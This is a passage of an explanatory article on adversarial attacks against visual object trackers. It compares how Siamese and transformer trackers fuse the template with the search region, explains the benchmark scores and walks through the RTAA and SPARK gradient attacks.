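# Adversarial vulnerability of transformer visual trackers compared with Siamese trackers

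## How visual trackers are tested and attacked

Visual object tracking is the computer-vision task of following one object through a video. A tracker receives the first frame with a box drawn around the object, and must mark the object in every later frame with a new box or, in some versions of the task, a pixel mask. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, robotics, video surveillance and sports analytics among its uses. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) points out that the target may belong to a category absent from the training data, so a detector built for cars or pedestrians will not work. The tracker also processes frames as they arrive, without access to future ones.

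An adversarial attack on a tracker is a deliberate and usually faint change to the pixels of the video that makes the predicted boxes wrong. Researchers wrote the first well-known attacks for Siamese trackers, which compare the object with each new frame by correlation. Transformer trackers, which use attention for this comparison, have since overtaken them on the standard benchmarks. This raises the questions of whether attention makes a tracker harder or easier to fool, and whether the changes that made the newer trackers more accurate also made them more fragile.

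Published findings on the adversarial robustness of transformer trackers conflict, sometimes within one paper. In *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) conclude that stronger cross-attention goes with greater adversarial robustness, but they also report that transformer trackers generally lost more of their score than other trackers under one of the attacks. The results depend heavily on what is measured and whether another laboratory would measure the same thing.

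### The template, the search region and the carried error

A typical tracker works with two image patches. The template is the patch, usually from the first frame, that shows the tracker what to follow. The search region is a crop of the current frame, centred on the last predicted position, and the tracker looks for the target only there. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, a paper on attacking drone trackers, write the arrangement as a single function:

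bₜ = F(z, sₜ; Θ)

Here z is the template, sₜ the search region at frame t, Θ the trained weights of the network and bₜ the predicted box.

The formula does not explicitly show that the position of sₜ depends on the previous prediction, bₜ₋₁. If a stationary target is 100 pixels wide and the search region is 400 pixels wide, a correct prediction centers the next crop on the target, with 150 pixels of background on either side. If the prediction is instead 150 pixels too far to the left, the next crop shifts left by the same amount, and the target touches the crop's right edge. The whole target is still inside, so a good prediction on this frame would re-center the following crop. A second 150-pixel miss to the left would put the target entirely outside the crop. The tracker must still output a box, which will then fall on background or a similar-looking object, and the next crop will be centered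 there.

A tracker is more exposed to attack than an image classifier because its errors can carry over from one frame to the next, while a classifier processes each image independently. An attacker who can force a few bad predictions in a row may not need to alter the rest of the video. A tracker that cannot re-detect a lost target recovers only if the object happens to move back into the crop it searches.

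Many recent trackers keep features from earlier frames as well as the template, which gives errors another way to persist. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong prediction in one of those frames, perhaps made during a brief occlusion, adds the wrong patch to the tracker's record of the target. The corrupted record then leads to another wrong prediction, and the errors compound. The paper's module, DTPTrack, gives each stored frame a learned reliability score but fixes the first frame's score at 1, because its box is known to be correct. When the module scored the first frame too, the tracker's result on the LaSOT dataset fell from 74.3 to 73.2. The loss is small and was measured on clean video, but it suggests that an uncorrupted template helps limit drift. Some attacks perturb the template as well as the search region.

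### Perturbations and the budget ε

Liang and colleagues state the attacker's usual problem as follows:

maximise L(F(z, sₜ + δ; Θ), yₜ) over δ, subject to |δ| ≤ ε

The perturbation δ is an array of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixels of the search region. The true box is yₜ, and the loss L grows as the prediction moves away from it. The perturbation budget ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. RTAA and SPARK, two gradient attacks that recur in this literature, used ε = 10 in their original settings, according to Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues. Most later studies stay near that value. With ε = 10, a pixel of brightness 120 can change to any value from 110 to 130. This shift is less than 4% of the full range and is hard to notice in a moving picture.

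The budget ε limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change, so an attack may alter every pixel by the full amount. Some attacks use a different kind of limit. The IoU attack, which works by trial and error on the tracker's output, limits the summed size of the noise (its L1 norm). Its strength therefore has no direct equivalent in ε, and it cannot really be compared with RTAA or SPARK at equal budget.

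The true box yₜ in the formula is an idealisation, since live video isn't annotated. RTAA instead uses pseudo-labels, which the attacker generates without a human annotator.

An attack's speed also matters, because a tracker may process dozens of frames a second. Online attacks solve the maximisation again for each frame. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran ten gradient steps per frame for both RTAA and SPARK. Offline attacks train a generator network in advance, which then produces each perturbation in a single pass. Online attacks are often stronger in experiments, but one that runs slower than the camera's frame rate is a poor model of a real threat.

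### What the attacker can access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim network and its weights. The attacker feeds in a frame, computes the loss and backpropagates it to the pixels. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would harm tracking more.

A black-box attack does not use the victim tracker's gradients, and it comes in two forms. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits altered versions of a frame to the victim, observes the boxes it returns, and keeps the alterations that push the box away from the target. This requires running the tracker several times per frame. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model they already have and applies it to the victim unchanged. This requires no gradients or outputs from the victim, but it works only to the extent that the two models share a weakness.

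An attacker needs both access to the tracker and an output from which to compute the attack's loss. This output, called the attack proxy, may be a list of candidate boxes with labels, a mask, or one final box. An attack written for candidate labels cannot run in white-box form on a tracker that produces only a final box, even if the attacker has all the weights. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues mark such pairs of attack and tracker as not applicable. These entries are not evidence of resistance, because a gradient attack written for the outputs the tracker does have might still work.

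### Overlap, datasets and scores

Nearly every tracking score is based on overlap, the intersection of the predicted and true boxes divided by their union. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 50 pixels sideways, the boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. The overlap is 1/3, although the predicted box still contains half of the object. A sideways shift of about 33 pixels lowers the overlap to 0.5, and a shift of only 14 pixels lowers it to 0.75.

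Benchmarks turn these per-frame values into scores in several ways. A success plot shows the share of frames whose overlap exceeds each threshold from 0 to 1, and the area under that curve (AUC) is the "success" score. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within a set distance of the true centre. An attack can affect the two scores differently. If it shrinks a 100 by 100 box to 50 by 50 around the correct centre, the overlap falls to 0.25 but precision does not change.

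The GOT-10k dataset uses average overlap (AO) together with SR0.5 and SR0.75, the shares of frames with overlap above 0.5 and 0.75. The main score in VOT, a series of annual tracking challenges that began in 2013, is expected average overlap (EAO), an estimate of the average overlap a tracker would reach on a large collection of short videos like those in the challenge.

| Dataset | Test videos | Character | Usual scores |
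|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 100 | everyday scenes with distracting backgrounds | success, precision |
| UAV123 | 123 | drone footage, small targets, changing viewpoint | success, precision |
| LaSOT | 280 | long videos, about 2,000 frames on average | success, precision |
| GOT-10k | 420 (Chen) or 180 (Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues) | short videos, object classes absent from the training set | AO, SR0.5, SR0.75 |
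| VOT short-term | varies by edition; 60 public videos in 2018 | short videos chosen for difficulty | EAO, accuracy, VOT robustness |

The two figures for GOT-10k cannot both describe the same set of videos, so comparing AO between papers requires caution. GOT-10k also has its own rule that competitors may train only on its training videos. Trackers are therefore often released with separate weights for GOT-10k, as MixFormer and ROMTrack were, so the same tracker name may refer to different networks on GOT-10k and LaSOT.

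In 2026, trackers derived from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, dominate the mask-based challenges. Čížek and colleagues report that they made up 92% of the entries to VOTS2026, the successor to the older VOT contests. One such tracker, SAM3RL, scores 78.4 on LaSOT. Among trackers that output boxes, transformers that use several past frames lead, and the best version of DTPTrack, from Huang and colleagues, scores 77.5 on LaSOT and has an AO of 80.3% on GOT-10k. OSTrack and ROMTrack, which attack papers often target, score 71.1 and 71.4 on LaSOT in the same comparison, so the robustness literature mostly describes trackers that score a few points below the best ones.

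### One-pass evaluation and restarts

In the simplest test, one-pass evaluation, the tracker starts on the first frame and runs to the end of the video without correction. Results on OTB100, UAV123, LaSOT and GOT-10k normally come from this protocol.

In older editions of VOT, the evaluation software declared a failure when the predicted box no longer overlapped the true one, and restarted the tracker with a correct box five frames later. The 2020 edition replaced this with anchors, which are restart frames set at constant intervals. *SOTVerse* (2022), a work on tracking evaluation, gives 50 frames as an example interval and adds that people checked each anchor to make sure it shows the whole target. A tracker that fails restarts from the nearest anchor and runs forwards or backwards through the video, whichever gives the longer stretch.

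The argument for restarting a tracker after it fails is statistical. *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers* (2015) makes it with a thought experiment in which a tracker has some typical overlap while it is on the target, may fail at critical points, and has zero overlap after a failure. Without restarts, those zeros enter the average. If every critical point causes a failure, the measured average is half the tracker's typical overlap.

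Two attacks that each succeed once can produce very different one-pass averages, mainly because of when the tracker fails. Suppose a tracker has a steady overlap of 0.7 on a 300-frame video. An attack that makes it lose the target permanently at frame 100 cuts the average to 0.23, a loss of two thirds. The same failure at frame 250 cuts the average to 0.58, a loss of one sixth.

If the tracker is restarted after each failure, VOT accuracy, the average overlap while tracking succeeds, stays at 0.7 with and without the attack, so accuracy alone does not show the attack's effect. Accuracy can even rise under attack if the tracker fails early in the hard stretches and leaves only easy frames to average. The attack worsens VOT robustness and, through it, EAO.

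A restart also gives the tracker a correct box, which removes the carried-over error that makes tracking attacks so damaging. A drone in flight gets no such correction, so one-pass scores are a better measure of the damage an attack would do in use. Restart protocols are better for measuring how often an attack succeeds.

The definition of VOT robustness, which is unrelated to adversarial robustness, has changed between editions. Older editions, including the 2018 one, count failures, so lower is better. Newer editions divide the length of successful tracking by the length of the video, so higher is better. The 2024 reproducibility study uses the newer definition, on data from the challenge that Kristan, Leonardis and colleagues report in *The Tenth Visual Object Tracking VOT2022 Challenge Results*. Its robustness figures are therefore not comparable with those from attack papers that used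 VOT2018.

### Relative drop and retained score

To compare trackers that start from different levels, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues compute the relative drop:

relative drop = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

The retained score is a tracker's score under attack. Ranking trackers by retained score can give the opposite order from ranking them by relative drop. Suppose an attack lowers one tracker's AO from 0.80 to 0.60 and another's from 0.40 to 0.32. The first tracker looks more fragile because its relative drop is larger, 25% against 20%. But its AO under attack is still almost twice the other's, so it would be the better choice where attacks are expected.

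Relative drop is also unstable when the clean score is low. Early Siamese trackers reach an SR0.75 of only about 0.10 on GOT-10k, so a fall of 0.02 is a 20% drop. For a tracker that starts at 0.70, the same fall is a drop of less than 3%.

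## How Siamese and transformer trackers compare the target with each new frame

To predict one box, a tracker must compare or mix the features of the template and the search region, a step called template–search fusion. Siamese and transformer trackers differ mainly in how and where they do this. They also differ in the head, the last layers of the network, which convert the fused features into boxes and so supply the attack proxy.

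### Correlation in SiamRPN and SiamRPN++

A Siamese tracker passes both patches through the same convolutional network, with the same weights, so that similar-looking things get similar features. It then slides the template features over the search features. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. This operation is cross-correlation. In one dimension, sliding a template [1, 2] along a search signal [0, 1, 2, 0] gives 2, 5 and 2, and the peak marks the match. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *SiamRPN++*, write the version in SiamFC, an early Siamese tracker, as

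f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b

Here z is the template, x the search region, φ the shared network and b a constant. The result is a single similarity map whose highest point gives the target's position but not its width or height.

SiamRPN gets the width and height from a region proposal network, a component borrowed from object detection. At each position of the map it places several anchors, which are boxes of preset shapes. For each anchor it predicts a classification score (target or background) and four regression values that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. Classification and regression each have their own correlation:

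A_cls = [φ(z)]_cls ⋆ [φ(x)]_cls

A_reg = [φ(z)]_reg ⋆ [φ(x)]_reg

One similarity map cannot hold all these numbers, so SiamRPN first expands the template features with a very large convolutional layer. Li and colleagues count 20 million parameters in its proposal network and 4 million in its feature extractor, an imbalance that makes training hard. DaSiamRPN keeps the same structure. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe it as re-ranking the candidate boxes to reduce the influence of background objects that resemble the target.

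SiamRPN++ changes both the network and the correlation. Earlier Siamese trackers used shallow networks similar to AlexNet, a 2012 design, because deeper ones did not improve tracking. Li and colleagues traced the problem to padding, the border values that deep networks add around their feature maps. Padding lets a network learn where in the crop a feature lies, so if the target is always in the middle of the training crops, the tracker learns to predict the middle whatever the image shows. A tracker trained this way with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, reached an EAO of only 0.14 on VOT2018. They then shifted the targets at random by up to 64 pixels during training, and the finished tracker reached 0.414.

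The new correlation is depth-wise, meaning that each of the 256 channels of the template features slides over the same channel of the search features, which produces 256 similarity maps. Some channels respond to particular kinds of object. For example, one gives high values on cars and low values on people. Depth-wise correlation uses about a tenth as many parameters as SiamRPN's correlation, and in the full tracker it raised the VOT2018 score from 0.390 to 0.414.

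SiamRPN++ runs a proposal block on features from each of three network depths and adds the outputs with learned weights. A search region of 255 pixels gives a 31 × 31 feature map. The template features are a 7 × 7 crop, which stays fixed for the whole video and fits into the map at 25 × 25 positions. With five anchors at each position, the head outputs 3,125 candidate boxes and a score for each. The tracker returns the best candidate after some post-processing.

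All these scores and regression values are differentiable functions of the pixels, so an attacker can backpropagate a loss from any of them to the image. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is not differentiable, because a tiny change to the image either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly. This hardly protects the tracker, since an attacker can change the choice by using gradients of the scores.

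### The attention formula

Transformer trackers replace correlation with attention. Attention works on a list of feature vectors, or tokens, each of which describes one small part of an image. Learned matrices turn every token into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key, which gives a list of similarity scores. It converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once:

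Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. If a query has scaled scores of 2 and 0 with two keys, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second.

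In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same image patch. In cross-attention, the queries come from one patch and the keys and values from another, so information flows from the second patch to the first. Transformers usually use multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. These heads are unrelated to the prediction head at the end of a tracker. *High-Performance Transformer Tracking* (2022), an extended version of the paper on the TransT tracker, points out that the attention formula does not account for a token's position in the image. Most transformer trackers therefore add a position code to each token.

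Correlation uses the template as a fixed filter. The result at one position depends only on the search features under the filter, and doubling those features doubles the result. In attention, the weights depend on the image, and every token can use information from every other, however far apart. Attention also outputs new feature vectors, while correlation outputs similarity scores, so a network can stack many attention layers and compare the two patches repeatedly.

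### TransT: separate features, then attention

TransT, introduced in *Transformer Tracking* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2021), was the first tracker to fuse the template and search region by attention alone. It kept the Siamese front end, in which a modified ResNet-50 processes the two patches separately. The template patch is 128 pixels wide and the search patch is 256. The network shrinks the width and height of both by a factor of eight, leaving 16 × 16 = 256 template tokens and 32 × 32 = 1,024 search tokens.

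The fusion network has two kinds of module. The ego-context augment module (ECA) applies self-attention within one patch:

X_EC = X + MultiHead(X + P, X + P, X)

The three arguments of MultiHead supply the queries, keys and values, and P is the position code. The module adds its result to the original X, so attention adjusts the features without replacing them. The cross-feature augment module (CFA) takes its queries from one patch and its keys and values from the other:

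X̃ = X_q + MultiHead(X_q + P_q, X_kv + P_kv, X_kv)

X_CF = X̃ + FFN(X̃)

The FFN is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Each fusion layer contains an ECA and a CFA for both the template and the search region, so information passes between them in both directions. After four such layers, a final CFA carries information from the template to the search region only, and its output goes to the head.

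TransT's head resembles that of a Siamese tracker, but without the anchors. For each of the 1,024 search tokens, it outputs a target-or-background score and the four coordinates of a box. The tracker then blends the scores with a Hanning window, which gives more weight to positions near the centre of the crop, and returns the box with the highest blended score. As in SiamRPN++, the scores and boxes are differentiable, and only the final selection of a box is not. Attacks written for Siamese candidate lists can therefore run on TransT with little change.

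Chen and colleagues also tested TransT with depth-wise correlation in place of cross-attention, which lowered its LaSOT score from 64.9 to 57.7. Removing the self-attention modules as well lowered it to 47.7. Without the Hanning window, the score of this last version fell further to 35.3, while the full tracker lost only two points. The correlation versions also had fewer layers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of attention from that of network size. The results do suggest that the weaker trackers relied more on the window's assumption that the target had hardly moved.

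### MixFormer: one network for extraction and fusion

TransT's convolutional network extracts features from the template and the search region separately, and the tracker then combines them. *MixFormer* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) merges these two steps, so the template influences how the network extracts features from the search region. MixFormer's backbone is a CvT, a transformer that also uses convolutions. It has three stages with 1, 4 and 16 attention blocks, and the resolution of the feature maps falls from one stage to the next.

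Each block joins the keys of the template (subscript t) and the search region (subscript s) into one list, and does the same with the values:

k_m = [k_t ; k_s], v_m = [v_t ; v_s]

template output = softmax(q_t k_mᵀ / √d) v_m

search output = softmax(q_s k_mᵀ / √d) v_m

Each query attends to keys from both the target and the new frame, so a single operation performs self-attention and cross-attention. Cui and colleagues varied how many of the 21 blocks mixed target and frame patches in this way, with plain self-attention in the rest. The LaSOT score rose from 65.8 with one mixing block to 68.1 with sixteen and 68.4 with all 21. The same kind of backbone followed by TransT's four fusion layers scored 66.9, so early mixing was not needed to get much of the benefit of attention.

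The released tracker uses an asymmetric version, in which the template queries meet only template keys:

template output = softmax(q_t k_tᵀ / √d) v_t

In this version, the search queries still attend to both template and search features, but information no longer flows from the search region back to the template. This keeps similar objects in the search region from contaminating the template features and lets the tracker compute those features once and reuse them. The speed rose from 19 to 25 frames a second, while the LaSOT score fell from 68.4 to 68.1. A perturbation confined to the current search region cannot change the template features on that frame.

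MixFormer, though, updates its templates by adding online templates cut from later frames to the first-frame template. A score prediction module rates these patches by comparing them with the first template, and every 200 frames the best-rated patch replaces the previous online template. Online templates taken at fixed intervals without this rating lowered the LaSOT score from 68.1 to 66.6, while using the rating raised it to 69.2.

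MixFormer's head is unlike those of the trackers above. Convolutional layers produce two probability maps, one for the top-left corner of the box and one for the bottom-right. The tracker computes each corner as an expectation, the average of all positions weighted by their probabilities:

corner = Σ pᵢ · positionᵢ

Suppose the map gives the left edge a probability of 0.6 at x = 100 and 0.4 at x = 200. The most probable position is 100, but the expectation is 140. If the probabilities change to 0.4 and 0.6, the most probable position jumps to 200, while the expectation moves only to 160. Because the expectation changes smoothly with the probabilities, the path from the pixels to the final coordinates is differentiable throughout. The tracker outputs one box and one confidence score, with no list of candidates, but anyone with white-box access can read the corner maps inside the network.

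The name MixFormer covers several networks. *MixFormer* (2023), a longer version of the paper, calls the original design MixCvT and adds MixViT, whose backbone is a plain vision transformer. MixFormerM, the version in the 2024 reproducibility study, adds a separate network, AlphaRefine, to draw a mask.

### OSTrack: template and search region in one vision transformer

OSTrack, introduced in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022), simplifies the design further by removing the separate fusion module. It uses an ordinary vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and makes a token from each. A template of 128 by 128 pixels gives 64 tokens, and a search region of 256 by 256 pixels gives 256. The tracker joins them into one sequence of 320 tokens, adds position codes and passes the sequence through the transformer's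 layers.

Self-attention over the joined sequence does the comparison. With z for the template and x for the search region, the output of one layer is

A = [W_zz V_z + W_zx V_x ; W_xz V_z + W_xx V_x]

Each W is a block of attention weights. W_zz and W_xx extract features by mixing tokens within the template and within the search region, respectively. W_xz brings template information into the search tokens, and W_zx brings search-region information into the template tokens. The asymmetric MixFormer omits W_zx, but OSTrack keeps it, so OSTrack's template features differ from frame to frame even though the template image never changes.

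Ye and colleagues call a tracker "one-stream" if it extracts features and relates the two patches in the same layers. MixFormer fits that definition too, but researchers use the term inconsistently. *Robust Object Modeling for Visual Tracking* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ROMTrack, describes MixFormer's attention as two-stream.

To save time, OSTrack discards search tokens that look like background. At layers 4, 7 and 10, it keeps the 70% of remaining search tokens with the highest attention weights to the central template token, averaged over the attention heads. About 88 of the 256 search tokens are left after the third cut, and the tracker fills the gaps with zeros before the prediction head. On LaSOT, this early candidate elimination made the tracker 13% faster and raised the score from 68.7 to 69.1. Choosing which tokens to keep is another step without a useful gradient.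 But every search token influences the others in at least four attention layers before it can be discarded, so gradients can still reach the pixels behind a discarded token.

The head outputs three maps of 16 by 16 positions: a score map, a map of small position corrections and a map of box widths and heights. The tracker multiplies the score map by a Hanning window, finds the position with the highest score and reads the box from the other two maps at that position. All three maps are differentiable, but the choice of the highest-scoring position is not.

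OSTrack differs from Siamese trackers in more than its use of attention. Ye and colleagues rebuilt STARK and SwinTrack, two trackers that extract features from each patch separately and then fuse them, with OSTrack's backbone, head and input size. The rebuilt trackers scored 67.6 and 68.0 on LaSOT, against 68.7 for OSTrack without candidate elimination. Pre-training made a larger difference. The same OSTrack scored 60.4 with no pre-training, 66.1 after training on labelled ImageNet images, and 68.7 after masked autoencoding, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images. A gap between OSTrack and SiamRPN++, on clean or attacked video, may therefore come from pre-training as much as from attention.

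### ROMTrack: two templates and a memory of the last frame

ROMTrack combines a template that ignores the search region with one that interacts with it. Cai and colleagues feed the first-frame patch into a vision transformer twice. One copy, the inherent template (it), uses only self-attention:

inherent output = softmax(q_it k_itᵀ / √d) v_it

The other copy is the hybrid template (ht). Its queries and those of the search region (sr) meet the keys of everything in the network:

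q = [q_ht ; q_sr], k = [k_vt ; k_it ; k_ht ; k_sr], v = [v_vt ; v_it ; v_ht ; v_sr]

hybrid and search output = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

The inherent template supplies clean information about the first frame and receives none from the current frame, while the hybrid template and the search region exchange information, as in OSTrack.

The extra entries marked vt are variation tokens, which carry the target's changing appearance from frame to frame. After layer k has processed frame t − 1, the tracker stores the hybrid template's features and reuses them on the next frame:

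vt(k, t) = ht(k, t − 1)

The hybrid template has by then absorbed information from the search region of frame t − 1, so the stored variation tokens describe the target as it recently looked. The tracker never cuts out a new template image. When Cai and colleagues replaced the tokens with features cut from the last predicted box, the LaSOT score fell to 65.0, compared with 69.3 for the full tracker and 68.8 with no variation tokens. Even without an explicit crop, a perturbation in one frame can still affect the next through the variation tokens.

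Using two templates helps modestly on clean video. Without variation tokens, the two-template design scored 68.8 on LaSOT, and versions with one kind of template scored 68.7. The gap was wider on an extension of LaSOT with new object classes and many similar distractors, where the two-template design scored 48.2, the inherent template alone scored 46.7, and the hybrid template alone scored 46.1. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to such distractors and to changes in appearance, not to adversarial attacks.

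ROMTrack's head, like OSTrack's, produces a score map, an offset map and a size map, and ends with the same non-differentiable choice. ROMTrack doesn't discard tokens along the way. Both trackers also have 384-pixel versions, which score about two points higher on LaSOT.

ROMTrack stores tokens from one earlier frame, whereas Huang and colleagues' best DTPTrack model processes the first template, three earlier frames and the current search region together. Each frame's tokens attend only to their own frame and earlier ones, so the current search region cannot alter the template features.

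### DiMP: a classifier learned during tracking

Discriminative trackers form a third family. In *Learning Discriminative Model Prediction for Tracking*, Bhat, Danelljan and colleagues (2019) objected that a Siamese template describes the target but ignores the background, which the tracker must distinguish from it. Their tracker, DiMP, learns a small convolutional filter that should give high values on the target and low values elsewhere. It first trains the filter on 15 altered copies of the first frame in ten optimisation steps. It adds later frames to the training set when its prediction is confident enough, and refines the filter every 20 frames, or sooner if a distractor appears. Applying the filter to a new frame gives a confidence map. A second branch predicts the overlap between the target and any proposed box, and DiMP adjusts a set of boxes step by step to raise their predicted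 overlap. The confidence map and the predicted overlap are both differentiable, but unlike SiamRPN, DiMP has no regression output for each candidate. PrDiMP keeps this structure and predicts probability distributions in both branches.

### Which outputs an attack can use

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues write that the newer transformer trackers predict the final output directly and no longer expose candidates and their labels. They therefore mark SPARK and RTAA, which need both classification and regression outputs, as not applicable to MixFormerM and ROMTrack. This description fits the original MixFormer design, which yields a single box, but it fits ROMTrack poorly. According to Cai and colleagues, ROMTrack's head gives a score, an offset and a size at each of 256 positions, which together describe 256 scored boxes. The existing attack code may not accept these outputs, but they contain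 the kind of information the attacks need, in differentiable form. OSTrack, which the 2024 experiments left out, has the same outputs.

The table lists the designs in their standard versions. The numbers of candidates for OSTrack and ROMTrack are for a 256-pixel search region.

| Tracker | Backbone | Place of fusion | Direction of information | Head output | Template updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
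| SiamRPN | shallow, AlexNet-like CNN | correlation after the backbone | template to search | score and box adjustment for each anchor | none |
| SiamRPN++ | ResNet-50 | depth-wise correlation at three depths | template to search | scores and boxes for 3,125 candidates | none |
| TransT | ResNet-50 | four attention layers and a final cross-attention, after the backbone | both ways, then template to search | scores and boxes for 1,024 candidates | none |
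| MixFormer | CvT | every attention block of the backbone | template to search (asymmetric version) | two corner maps, averaged into one box; one confidence score | online templates, every 200 frames |
| OSTrack | vision transformer | every layer of the backbone | both ways | score, offset and size maps, 256 positions | none |
| ROMTrack | vision transformer | every layer of the backbone | both ways for the hybrid template; outward only for the inherent one | score, offset and size maps, 256 positions | no new template; variation tokens from the previous frame |
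| DiMP | ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | learned filter applied after the backbone | stored frames to current frame | confidence map; box refined by predicted overlap | filter refined every 20 frames or when a distractor appears |

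## Four attacks written for Siamese trackers, and what each needs from its victim

Most comparisons of tracker robustness use four attacks published at computer-vision conferences in 2020 and 2021: RTAA, SPARK, the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) and the IoU attack. Each original paper tests its attack on at least one tracker from the SiamRPN family, and later researchers have often rerun the released code. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues reran it to compare seven trackers, and Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024) reran it in *LRR* to test a defence that reconstructs each search region before the tracker processes it.

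RTAA and SPARK compute gradients on every frame. The IoU attack tries different noise and checks how the predicted box moves, while CSA trains a network in advance to produce the noise.

### RTAA: correct and false labels

*Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced RTAA, which starts from the training loss of a tracker such as DaSiamRPN. That loss compares the network's output for each of N candidate boxes with two labels. The class label p_c is either target or background, and the box label p_r gives a position, width and height. The classification loss L_c and the box loss L_r measure how badly the output fits p_c and p_r respectively.

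RTAA takes its "correct" labels from the box that the tracker predicted on the previous frame. Candidates that overlap this box enough count as target and the others as background. RTAA then makes a false version of each label. It swaps target and background to get p_c\*, and it shifts and rescales the box by random amounts to get p_r\*:

x\* = x + δ_offset, y\* = y + δ_offset

w\* = w · δ_scale, h\* = h · δ_scale

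The adversarial loss is the difference between the losses for the correct and the false labels, summed over the candidates:

L_adv = Σ { [L_c(p_c) − L_c(p_c\*)] + λ [L_r(p_r) − L_r(p_r\*)] }

Here λ is a fixed weight. The value of L_adv is high when the tracker's output fits the false labels better than the correct ones. RTAA raises it in M small steps:

I₍ₘ₊₁₎ = Iₘ + α · sign(rₘ), α = ε / M

Iₘ is the search region at step m, and rₘ is the gradient of L_adv with respect to its pixels. Jia and colleagues write that they minimise L_adv, but adding the sign of the gradient increases it, and this increase harms the tracker.

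From the second attacked frame onwards, RTAA adds the previous frame's final perturbation before taking any new steps. Consecutive search regions look alike, so the old noise still has some effect. On OTB100, starting this way reduced DaSiamRPN's scores more than attacking every frame from scratch did. The old noise and new steps could together exceed ε, so an implementation has to clip the result. The pseudocode that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give for RTAA includes a clipping operation.

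Jia and colleagues also tested the two halves of the loss separately on DaSiamRPN. Attacking the box labels did more damage than attacking the class labels, and attacking both did the most.

### One RTAA step on a single frame

Suppose ε = 10 and M = 10, so α = 1, and for simplicity the tracker has only two candidates. Candidate A covers the object, and candidate B covers a bush beside it. The tracker gives A a 0.9 probability of being the target and B a 0.2 probability. The correct labels are target for A and background for B, because A overlaps the previous box and B does not, but RTAA reverses these labels.

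If L_c is the usual cross-entropy, the loss for a label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the tracker gives that label. For A, the loss is 0.1 with the correct label and 2.3 with the false one, a difference of −2.2. For B, the losses are 0.2 and 1.6, a difference of −1.4. The classification part of L_adv is therefore −3.6. A value of zero would mean the tracker fits both sets of labels equally well.

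The box part works the same way. If the correct label is a box of 100 by 80 pixels centred at (200, 150), an offset of 20 and a scale of 1.2 turn it into a false box of 120 by 96 pixels centred at (220, 170).

The attacker now backpropagates L_adv to the search region. Suppose a pixel of brightness 120 has a gradient of 0.003 and its neighbour of brightness 90 has a gradient of −2. The first pixel becomes 121 and the second becomes 89. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so both move by one level.

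The attacker then runs the tracker on the altered search region. If the probabilities are now 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, the classification part of L_adv has risen from −3.6 to −2.2. If B outscores A after nine more steps, the tracker returns the bush, and the next search region is centred there. RTAA always takes its labels from the previous prediction, so after this first success its loss no longer refers to the real object. On the next frame, it treats the bush as the correct target and pushes the tracker away from the bush as well.

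### SPARK: noise that accumulates

SPARK also begins with a list of scored candidates. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SPARK*, define its loss as

f = y_true − max(yᵢ), over all candidates i that do not overlap the true box

The "true" box is the one the tracker would choose on the clean frame, and y_true is its score on the attacked frame. When f falls below zero, some candidate elsewhere in the search region has outscored the true box. The boxes only determine which candidates are compared, and the gradient comes from the scores. In a targeted version, the second term is the score of the best candidate centred at a position the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker steer the tracker along a path.

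SPARK subtracts the sign of the gradient and RTAA adds it, because SPARK's loss shrinks as tracking gets worse and RTAA's grows. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues connect the difference with research on separating a gradient's direction from its size, but the loss functions are enough to explain it.

Before designing SPARK, Guo and colleagues tried simpler attacks on a SiamRPN tracker with an AlexNet backbone. They chose a false path for each OTB100 video and counted an attack as successful on a frame if the predicted centre came within 20 pixels of that path. An attack using ten signed gradient steps per frame succeeded on 69.6% of frames, but it took 326 milliseconds per frame and changed each pixel by 5.88 levels on average. When they computed new noise only every tenth frame and reused it in between, the success rate fell to 53.7% because the noise became less effective as the scene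 changed.

SPARK keeps the old noise but corrects it on each frame. The total perturbation Eₜ is a sum of increments:

Eₜ = e₍ₜ₀₎ + … + e₍ₜ₋₁₎ + eₜ

Every 30 frames, the attack resets the sum and takes ten gradient steps to compute a new starting perturbation. On the frames in between, it takes only two steps to compute the new increment eₜ. Each step changes a pixel by 0.3 levels, and the attack then clips the result.

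So that the accumulated noise stays faint, SPARK minimises f plus a penalty:

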